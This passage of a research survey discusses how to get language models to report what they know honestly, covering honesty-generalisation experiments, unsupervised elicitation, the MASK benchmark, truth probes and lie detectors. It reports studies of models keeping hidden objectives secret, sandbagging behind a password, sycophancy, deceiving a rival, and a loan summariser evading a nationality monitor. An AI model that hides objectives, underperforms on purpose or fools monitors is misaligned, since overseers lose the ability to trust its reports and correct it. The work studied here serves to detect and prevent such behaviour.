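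They reply that mistakes about meaning are dangerous only if they line up with a particular harm, and that training does not reward this. But an AI agent that searches for plans the guardrail will accept could find the cases where experts are wrong. The paper leaves hostile queries and agents built on the Predictor for later work. Bengio says developers would have to design those agents not to exploit the guardrail.

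### A specification without an algorithm

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the conversion but don't give a finished algorithm. Software that carried it out would have to decide what counts as a fact, and their examples show how hard this is. They use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact (LawZero's example is "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer"), but they also treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. If the software gave factual wording to whatever scientists consider settled, the Predictor would learn from the data that factual wording means expert endorsement.

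Developers could avoid this by recording only what instruments showed. Zagreb's average temperature in 2024, an example LawZero uses, would then no longer count as a factual observation, because people infer it from thermometers that may be faulty. The data would be more reliable but would contain fewer direct examples of factual wording used for claims about the world beyond the instruments.

The paper proposes several tests but reports no results from them. Developers could ask about the same claim in factual wording and as a communication act, check that answers survive paraphrase and translation, and try factual questions on subjects where the data mostly contains communication acts. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned the risk that latent statements would drift in meaning, which he could not completely rule out. He suggested checking their meanings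 against those of a normal language model. This check might reveal a strange new meaning, but it may not reveal that the Predictor is reporting expert opinion, because a normal language model also learned from what people say. More directly, developers could withhold from the Predictor measurements that proved experts wrong, then see whether its answers match the measurements or the experts.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio thinks developers could build the system step by step and keep almost all their current techniques and data. According to the 2026 paper, the Predictor would not start from a pre-trained language model, although fine-tuning one on converted data could provide early evidence. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work was under way and that they were evaluating each component in turn.

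As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an implementation or test of the conversion. LawZero's research page describes no experiments on converted text, but the page is incomplete and also omits the paper on the disinterested Predictor.

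## Whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have run many experiments on ordinary language models to see whether training on easy questions improves answers to hard ones. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposed a version that tests honesty. It requires test questions the trainers could not check, but someone must know the answers to score the results. The experimenters therefore pick questions they can answer and train the model as if they could not.

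### An answer key kept out of training

Christiano's example is a language model that predicts both English and French text but was trained on few translations. Its supervisors know no French. They can use a textbook to check its answers about grammar and a dictionary to check its answers about word meanings, but they cannot check its answers about a writer's tone. They train it on grammar and meanings, and bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone. The model must already have some information about tone, since it uses tone to predict the next words, so the experiment tests whether its answers reflect that information.

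The French sentence "Ce film n'est pas terrible" is a good test question. It looks like faint praise ("this film isn't terrible"), but French speakers use it to mean that a film isn't much good. A supervisor with a dictionary would probably conclude that the writer quite liked the film. The intended policy would report disappointment, while a policy that predicts the supervisor's answer would report approval. Most sentences don't distinguish the two policies because their tone matches their literal meaning.

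Christiano guessed that training on grammar and meanings alone would fail. He was more hopeful if the supervisors also rewarded answers about tone for being plausible and consistent, which they can judge without knowing French. The supervisors would then train everything in this grid except the last cell:

| | Grammar | Meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
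| Model gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Model gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Not trained |

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80 per cent. Christiano thought that enough consistency checks would leave only a few isolated ways of answering, and that answering truthfully might be the easiest of these to learn, but the commenter thought that the checks would leave a continuous range, from complete honesty to answers that are coherent but often wrong.

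The design also has a weakness that Christiano pointed out. Bilingual people have written a great deal about French, so honest answers about tone resemble text the model has already learned to predict. When a model says that the film disappointed the writer, it could be predicting what a French teacher would say. The experiment can therefore distinguish honesty from predicting these supervisors, but not from predicting somebody better informed. Christiano thought a model that plays StarCraft but has never read about the game would make a more convincing test.

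Christiano did not expect models like GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy. He expected more mundane failures first, and thought that if existing models generalised well, the instrumental policy would become the main remaining reason for pessimism.

### Results from 2021 to 2024

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021, a set of 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods. The best model they tested answered 58 per cent truthfully, against 94 per cent for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones because they were better at predicting what people write. That trend has not lasted. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to classify proposed answers to these questions as true or false, and it got about 91 per cent right. Classifying answers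 is easier than writing them, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A high score also does not indicate that a model has learned the intended policy, because the true answers are in reference books and a model that predicts a well-informed person would give them too.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied "weak-to-strong generalisation" by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an added incentive to be confident, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It can't have copied its teacher exactly, or it would have made all the teacher's mistakes. But it still copied some of them, and Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than the small model's errors were for GPT-4. Wen and colleagues have since left out the weak teacher's labels altogether.

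Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on easy questions, such as primary-school science, often worked almost as well on hard questions as training on the hard ones themselves. Exam questions have published answers, so an honest model and one that predicts an examiner would do equally well. Later tests also make the result look less general. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to rank sequences of computer commands by whether they were malicious. Given one malicious and one safe sequence chosen at random, the classifier ranked them correctly 87 per cent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter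 one.

### Labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues wanted to train models without any labels from people. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that a pre-trained model finds easy to predict from one another. For a dataset *D* of questions *x* with labels *y*, it looks for a high value of

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

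The sum measures how well the model predicts each label given all the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The developers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

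This worked about as well as training on the benchmarks' own correct labels. Accuracy was 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, against 92.0 per cent with correct labels, and 77.0 per cent on solutions to school mathematics problems, against 78.1 per cent. On Alpaca, a dataset where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the method scored 68.0 per cent, against 65.5 per cent for training on ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

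Their most relevant test for honesty used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers were known, but five human annotators guessed the genders correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The model was right about 80 per cent of the time, whether it used its own labels or correct ones. A model that predicted the annotators' guesses would have been right much less often. However, blogs often mention who wrote them, so the training text probably connects writing style with gender in many places. The test can therefore distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that predicts annotators' guesses, but not from one that predicts what the text would have stated.

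When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, the method did no better than guessing. The method can find a concept only if it is already salient, or prominent, in the model. It would therefore find honest answers only if they were more salient than other consistent ways of answering.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods closed most of the same gap. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label brought its accuracy within one percentage point of what it achieved with correctly labeled examples in the prompt. On mathematics, fine-tuning the model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked nearly as well as using correct labels. Much of the original improvement may have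 come from showing the model what sort of answer to give. With the full training sets, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the correct labels. The consistency rule showed which answers to a question had the same truth value, so the method could use one obviously false answer to label several doubtful ones. They also could not reproduce the original method's results, although they used its published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before it had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with correct labels could stop at the peak, but the method is meant for situations where nobody has them.

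Canavan and colleagues then tested a range of such methods on data where something other than truth was salient. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

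They also used statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for both accuracy and political stance. When prompted to say whether the statements were correct, every method except certain combinations of many classifiers sorted them mainly by political leaning. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, all the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the mathematics. Combining unsupervised methods with easy labelled examples sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of these problems.

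These tests show that a search for consistent answers can find what a person believes. They do not quite show the instrumental policy, because nobody rewarded the models for agreeing with the character or for tracking politics. Canavan and colleagues also did not test methods that fine-tune the model itself.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects such methods to description length. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under the pre-trained model. According to one of its theorems, a model can improve itself this way if the pre-trained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. For a language model, that process is largely people writing. If nearly all of them share a mistake, like the thousand people who copied the newspaper's misprint, the most coherent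 answer may repeat it.

### Teaching models to admit faults

Other researchers train a model to admit things about itself that are easy to check, then ask about things it has reason to hide. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The model gave a false answer in half of them. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

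The researchers tested the retrained model on four long tasks whose instructions gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors but use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. The researchers then asked whether it had a hidden objective and graded its replies with an F1 score, which is 1 if the model admits every hidden objective and never admits one it doesn't have. The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having one and scored 0, while the retrained model scored 0.98. The retrained model also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. Asking whether it had done anything harmful worked less well, and the training did not make it less likely to carry out the hidden objective.

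A model that predicted its questioner's beliefs could not have done this, since the questioner's wording was the same with or without a hidden objective. But the objective was written in the model's instructions, where anyone with access could read it. Li and colleagues note that the model reports what its instructions were, whether or not it followed them successfully. Predicting what a careful reader of the whole conversation would say produces the same admissions as honesty.

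*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) deals with a harder kind of fact, the habits a model has picked up beyond its training examples. The researchers used three models that had learned to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on narrow data. Such a model might report narrowly that it can claim the moon is made of cheese, or broadly that it gives false information. Broad reports are more useful to an auditor, who can already read the training data. The models gave some broad reports, but in the hardest case, German-cities, a different method produced more. Here too, people can check the facts by observing what the model does.

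*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared many methods on five cases in which a Claude model says things it apparently knows to be false. No method was allowed to train on labels from these cases. Without intervention, the models were honest 27 per cent of the time on average. Training them on unrelated data to answer honestly when a user encourages deception raised this to 52 per cent, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65 per cent. More elaborate methods, including training a separate honest personality, did worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) defends that approach on the grounds that the honest personality exists only in extra weights that developers switch off during normal use, so training it cannot change how the main model behaves.

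Two of the cases resemble inaccessible information. In one, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. An overseer who cannot read the cipher cannot tell that the denial is false, but the model's obedience shows that it understood the instructions. In the other, they trained the model to solve mathematics problems as well as the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 when it did not. Without the password, the model therefore simulated somebody who knows less than it does, much as a human simulator would.

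General honesty training improved the model's answers even without the password. This is some of the most encouraging evidence that a model can stop imitating a weaker source without anyone correcting its answers. But it is unclear whether the model represented its imitations as wrong. When it wrote the user's next message in a conversation, it called 77 per cent of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40 per cent of its correct ones. The experimenters had trained the model to give correct answers as well as to imitate the weaker source. Nobody can train a model on correct answers to questions whose answers are unknown.

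Training on true answers does not automatically make a model more honest in general. In the forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models to guess an author's gender, using either true or false labels, and then gave them unrelated tests, such as questions about topics that the Chinese state censors. The training changed the models' behaviour in the same way whether the labels were true or false, so the models apparently did not treat a wrong label as a lie. The successful experiments all used examples about honesty itself, such as an admission of error or a refusal to deceive.

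### Asking for an evaluator nobody has

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes adding a description of the evaluator to every training example. During training, each description accurately describes a flawed evaluator. When people later use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. Harris and colleagues hope the model will learn to adapt its answers to the description, and will do so even for an ideal evaluator, which never appeared in training.

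Harris and colleagues first tried this with political bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,300 prompts, with replies written from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one version with the correct viewpoint as a label, one with shuffled labels and one with no labels. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of prompts that asked for opposite sides of an issue. With the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training, the model trained on correct labels was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent for shuffled labels and 49.8 per cent for none. Llama was even-handed 82.0 per cent of the time before any of this training, so the correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. Claude wrote the training replies and another Claude model did the grading, so Harris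 and colleagues treat the numbers only as an indication of direction.

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5 7B had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for pointing this out and *s* for agreeing. *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label indicated how "suggestible" the evaluator was. In the test, with the label at 0 per cent, the model agreed with 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with about 48 per cent for the models with shuffled labels or none. The model learned to follow the label in six of nine training runs and remained as sycophantic as before in the other three.

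The reward in this experiment already favoured honesty in half of the training cases, because correcting the user earned a higher reward than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1. The model only had to extend this pattern from fairly strict evaluators to a completely strict one. The experiment also used sums that anyone can check, so it included no question where the true answer and the best evaluator's answer might differ.

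Unlike the other methods, evaluation-conditioned training deliberately teaches something like the instrumental policy. The model learns to give whatever answer the described evaluator would score best, and people then try to describe an evaluator who rewards only the truth. For the guarded diamond, they might describe one who knows exactly what happened in the vault. To satisfy this evaluator, the model would still have to translate its own representation of the theft into words, but it could instead answer as an expert who has only watched the video would.

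Harris and colleagues discuss the related objection that the model may interpret a label as referring to the evaluators developers really use and ignore a description of an impossible evaluator. They expect the model to take the description at least somewhat seriously, since it is often the best information available about the evaluator, but they are uncertain.

### A test that would separate the policies

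To distinguish honesty from imitation, an experiment needs questions whose true answers differ both from what the supervisors would say and from what the best-informed person would say. It also needs evidence that the model has worked out those answers, and they must not appear in text the model has learned to predict. Each experiment above fails at least one of these conditions, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that perfect scores on the training questions cannot make up for that.

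A simulated warehouse could provide all of them. Software would record where every box is, and a model would learn to predict the camera footage. Supervisors who see only the footage would train the model to answer questions about scenes where the footage is reliable. In the test scenes, somebody has tampered with the camera so well that even an expert studying the footage believes a stolen box is still on the shelf. A faint disturbance elsewhere in the footage would let the model infer the theft, and its predictions would show whether it had. For example, it might predict that the box will be missing when a lorry is loaded an hour later.

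Suppose the model correctly predicts the missing box in 900 of 1,000 such scenes. For all 900, an honest model should answer that the box is gone, while one that predicts what people would say should answer that it is on the shelf. A mixture of answers would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent the theft without having learned to report it. To help with this, Christiano proposes training a second copy that is also trained on the true answers for some tampered scenes. If the second copy answers correctly on new tampered scenes and the first does not, the first had the information but had not learned to report it.

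## Whether a model has beliefs to report and whether they can be read

Critics dispute the warehouse experiment's assumptions that there is a right answer about the stolen box and that a model could know it without reporting it. If there is no right answer independent of what people would say, the intended policy and the instrumental policy hardly differ. If language models have no beliefs, they can't report them honestly or dishonestly.

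### Is there a real answer?

In 2021 a commenter objected to Christiano on philosophical grounds that any "real" answer is ultimately a human one. On this view, an answer can only be more or less useful for some purpose, and the two policies differ only in whether they imitate people directly or indirectly.

Christiano also replied that everybody in the discussion already accepted that people can be mistaken or manipulated, and that this is enough to distinguish imitating them from answering honestly. He thought he didn't need a general definition of honesty because he treated only two things as fundamental: training algorithms, which anyone can run, and predictions about how those algorithms could lead to disaster. In his view, words like "honest" help people find such disasters and look for ways to prevent them. He compared this with mathematics, where people first agree on what counts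 as a valid proof and then build shared intuitions.

The commenter still expected vague categories to cause trouble, and for some questions they do. One rough test is whether the answer affects later events regardless of what anyone thinks about it. If the intruder copied customer records, the records may turn up for sale even though the guards believe nobody came in. The earlier question about good art fails this test, so a model that answers it by predicting a viewer's taste isn't hiding anything. Many questions mix the two kinds. The answer to "Is this vault secure enough?" depends on how long the lock would resist a drill and on how much risk the owner will accept. A model has to know about people to answer the second part, but it could still answer the first part honestly or dishonestly.

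### Beliefs inferred from answers

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has a belief if one can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test how well such predictions work without deciding whether the interpretationists are right.

They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. Each case came with 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of the decisions should get the same answer from anyone who simply weighs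 the expected gains and losses. For example, one prompt called for screening anyone with at least a 33.3 per cent chance of disease, another made missing a sick patient twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third offered a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability that the model chooses to act on prompt *j* is then

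$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0,$$

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers α and β belong to the prompt and stay the same for every patient, so only *z* changes from case to case. If α were 2.77 and β were 2, for instance, the model would recommend screening half the time at a belief of 20 per cent, and about 88 per cent of the time at 40 per cent.

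They inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

A model's stated probability turned out to be a good measure of its inferred belief. Let *c* be the share of pairs in the right order. The comparison is

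$$\frac{c_{\text{stated probability}}-0.5}{c_{\text{all other answers}}-0.5},$$

which exceeded 90 per cent for the best models. If all the other answers together ordered 90 per cent of pairs correctly, for example, a stated probability that ordered 87 per cent on its own would score 92.5 per cent. The strongest models also gave nearly the same decisions however the problem was framed, while weaker ones often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision.

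A model's beliefs about the same patient also varied between conversations. The researchers had two of the models write several passages of reasoning about that patient, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between passages accounted for about half of the variation in each model's stated probabilities.

The study covers only yes-or-no facts and single decisions, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The study also leaves Christiano's problem open, because all 16 measurements are answers to people's questions. A model that simulated a competent doctor would fit the formula too, since doctors have beliefs. The researchers checked whether the models' decisions contained information about the real outcome that the inferred belief lacked, and found very little for capable models.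 This is evidence against those models acting on one belief and stating another. But a model that simulated a doctor throughout could also pass this check, because its decisions and its stated probabilities would both come from the doctor's beliefs.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Tests like TruthfulQA reward a model for knowing more, whether or not it is honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge by prompting a model under two conditions about the same fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing publicity for a client. The other prompts are neutral. Three are direct questions about the fact, and if the answer is yes or no, there are two more indirect questions. A second language model extracts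 the claim from each reply.

Under MASK's definitions, a model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its answer to the neutral questions, and is inaccurate if that neutral answer differs from the truth. Evasive replies do not count as lies, and neither do cases where the neutral answers contradict each other. Friedl and colleagues also define honesty by comparing an answer with a belief, but they take the belief from the system's internal model, whereas MASK takes it from other answers.

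Across 1,500 examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Grok 2 in 63.0 per cent. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (correlation −0.60). These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but the result still shows that a model can be more accurate without being more honest.

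MASK detects models that change their answer under pressure, but the instrumental policy need not do this. After an undetected theft of the guarded diamond, a human simulator says the diamond is safe, whether it is asked neutrally or under pressure. Its pressured statement *S* matches its neutrally elicited belief *B*, so MASK would record an honest model with a mistaken belief. If the theft also fooled whoever wrote the answer key, MASK would score the model as accurate too.

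### Acting a part

The label "lie" can also be wrong when MASK does find a difference. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a MASK prompt that asks the model to play a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reassuring answer dishonest, but an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying to the audience. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

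Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" false but honest. An experimenter who had measured that belief in a conversation without the prompt would have labelled the statement a lie.

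A model can give a false answer without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare a stick insect, whose body fools predators without any plan, with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. They describe a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to write more critically about the disfavoured applicants. The summaries do not show whether it planned to fool the monitor or simply acquired a habit of phrasing.

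### Reading truth from activations

A model's answers don't settle these questions, so many researchers look at its activations, the numbers its network calculates while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights so that the score separates true statements from false ones, then apply the probe to new text.

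In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for such weights without using any labels. Their method takes a statement and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and looks for a probe whose probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ make the following quantity small:

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalises the uninformative answer of 50 per cent for both statements. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes the result as evidence that models represent whether a statement is factual even when they generate the wrong answer.

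But any property that exactly one statement in each pair has will satisfy this rule. "Alice would agree with this" works as well as "this is true" if Alice has an opinion on every question. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this for all such properties and built datasets on which the method found a character's opinion instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues later found similar results with newer methods.

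Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes fitted on prompts without Bob still recovered most of the correct answers on prompts with Bob, especially from the middle layers. This suggests that training a model to give wrong answers need not erase the right ones. But Smith and colleagues raise a difficulty with such models, which may "know" that their answers are false or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

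*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a probe's results can be misread in this kind of experiment. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for reporting it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.006 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

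One might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth. But in conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could be reading either. With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}=0.994.$$

The failed truth probe predicted very accurately what the model was supposed to say. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000, so the truth was still readable, though this probe also had about twice as many examples. In another test, two probes that both read the bit perfectly in conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Perfect results on one kind of case are therefore weak evidence of what a probe reads on another.

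The game is simple and its prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of the text. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions Jayabahu tested deceived reliably. The remedy also requires conversations with rivals in which someone has recorded the true bit. The equivalent for the guarded diamond would be recordings of thefts that nobody noticed, correctly labelled as thefts.

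### How well probes work in 2026

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B across five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes did poorly, scoring only about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to a science question when a user who claims to be an expert prefers a different one.

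A probe trained on every kind together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. The model therefore represented the difference, but the researchers needed labelled examples of sycophancy to find it, which they could get by comparing the model's first answers with its later ones. Post-training seems to have made the difference harder to find. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pre-trained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

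Probes are also less reliable for facts a model has to work out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found them reliable mainly for facts the model can recall, and much less reliable when judging a statement requires calculating and storing intermediate results. This makes them less useful for Christiano's purposes, because a model would have to infer most inaccessible facts from other evidence.

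A lie detector can score well on average and still perform poorly in use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified cases. At 1 per cent, which is still about 100 false alarms in 10,000 neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 per cent. Detection also depends on the kind of lie. The detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) almost perfectly recognised lies that a prompt had asked for, but mostly did little better than chance on spontaneous ones.

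More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. The tasks include deception games, instructions to lie and characters who have behaved badly. Probes trained on this data reportedly detect sabotage, as well as deception the model does not put into words. But such a collection can include only falsehoods that a person or another AI model can recognise.

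### "True" and "what people call true"

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting truth or what well-informed people would call true. Training should favour representing the second, because it helps a language model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier studies found in language models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. In the earlier example of a misprinted date that a thousand people copied, a probe that detects this property would favour the misprint.

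There is some evidence that models represent truth and opinion separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a truth probe with a probe for what people of a past era believed. The two used almost unrelated combinations of activations, so the truth probe was not simply detecting the beliefs of that era. But its labels came from people today, who know those beliefs were false, so it might still be detecting present-day opinion. To rule this out, researchers would need examples of false claims that nearly every expert now believes, and nobody can identify those.

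More labels of the usual kind do not help decide between the two interpretations of the probe, because they fit both equally well, just as they fit both policies. Withholding knowledge from the people who write the labels, as in the French experiment, would show only that a probe reads something more accurate than those people's opinions.

Researchers can also test what a model uses a representation for. If some activations represent that the diamond has gone, altering them should change the model's predictions about later events, such as the thief trying to sell it. Altering a representation of what the guard believes should instead change predictions about the guard. This test needs no labels for undetected thefts, but someone still has to find the right activations and know which predictions to check. Results so far are discouraging for the most general probes. Ying and colleagues found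 that shifting a model's activations along a direction shared by all the kinds of truth they studied slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it. The shared direction may therefore contain information that the model does not use when it answers.

### Testing a detector without certain examples

Evaluating any detector requires cases whose correct label is known. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has suitable examples of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create false beliefs to achieve something. Observers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know that it wants food or safety. But they are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. A model that only chats also takes no actions outside the conversation that could contradict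 its words.

They consider several ways around this. One is to look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. This suits Christiano's problem better, because a human simulator need not intend to deceive anyone, so even a perfect detector of deceptive intent could miss it. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning reduce the guesswork, since a model sometimes writes that it plans to deceive. But a detector trained on those labels may only learn to spot the written plan, and could then fail on models that deceive without writing one.

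Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents that treat some claim as fact, and then train it to lie about that claim. The model sometimes does not adopt the belief, so they have to check, but asking the model no longer works once it has been trained to lie. Agents that use tools provide better evidence, because what an agent does may contradict what it reports. However, agents' behaviour outside the laboratory usually has many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there.

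Detectors trained on simple, instructed lies may also work on serious deception. Smith and colleagues do not predict that they will fail, but object that without clear examples nobody can show that they work, and developers would want that evidence before stopping a deployment because of a probe's warning.
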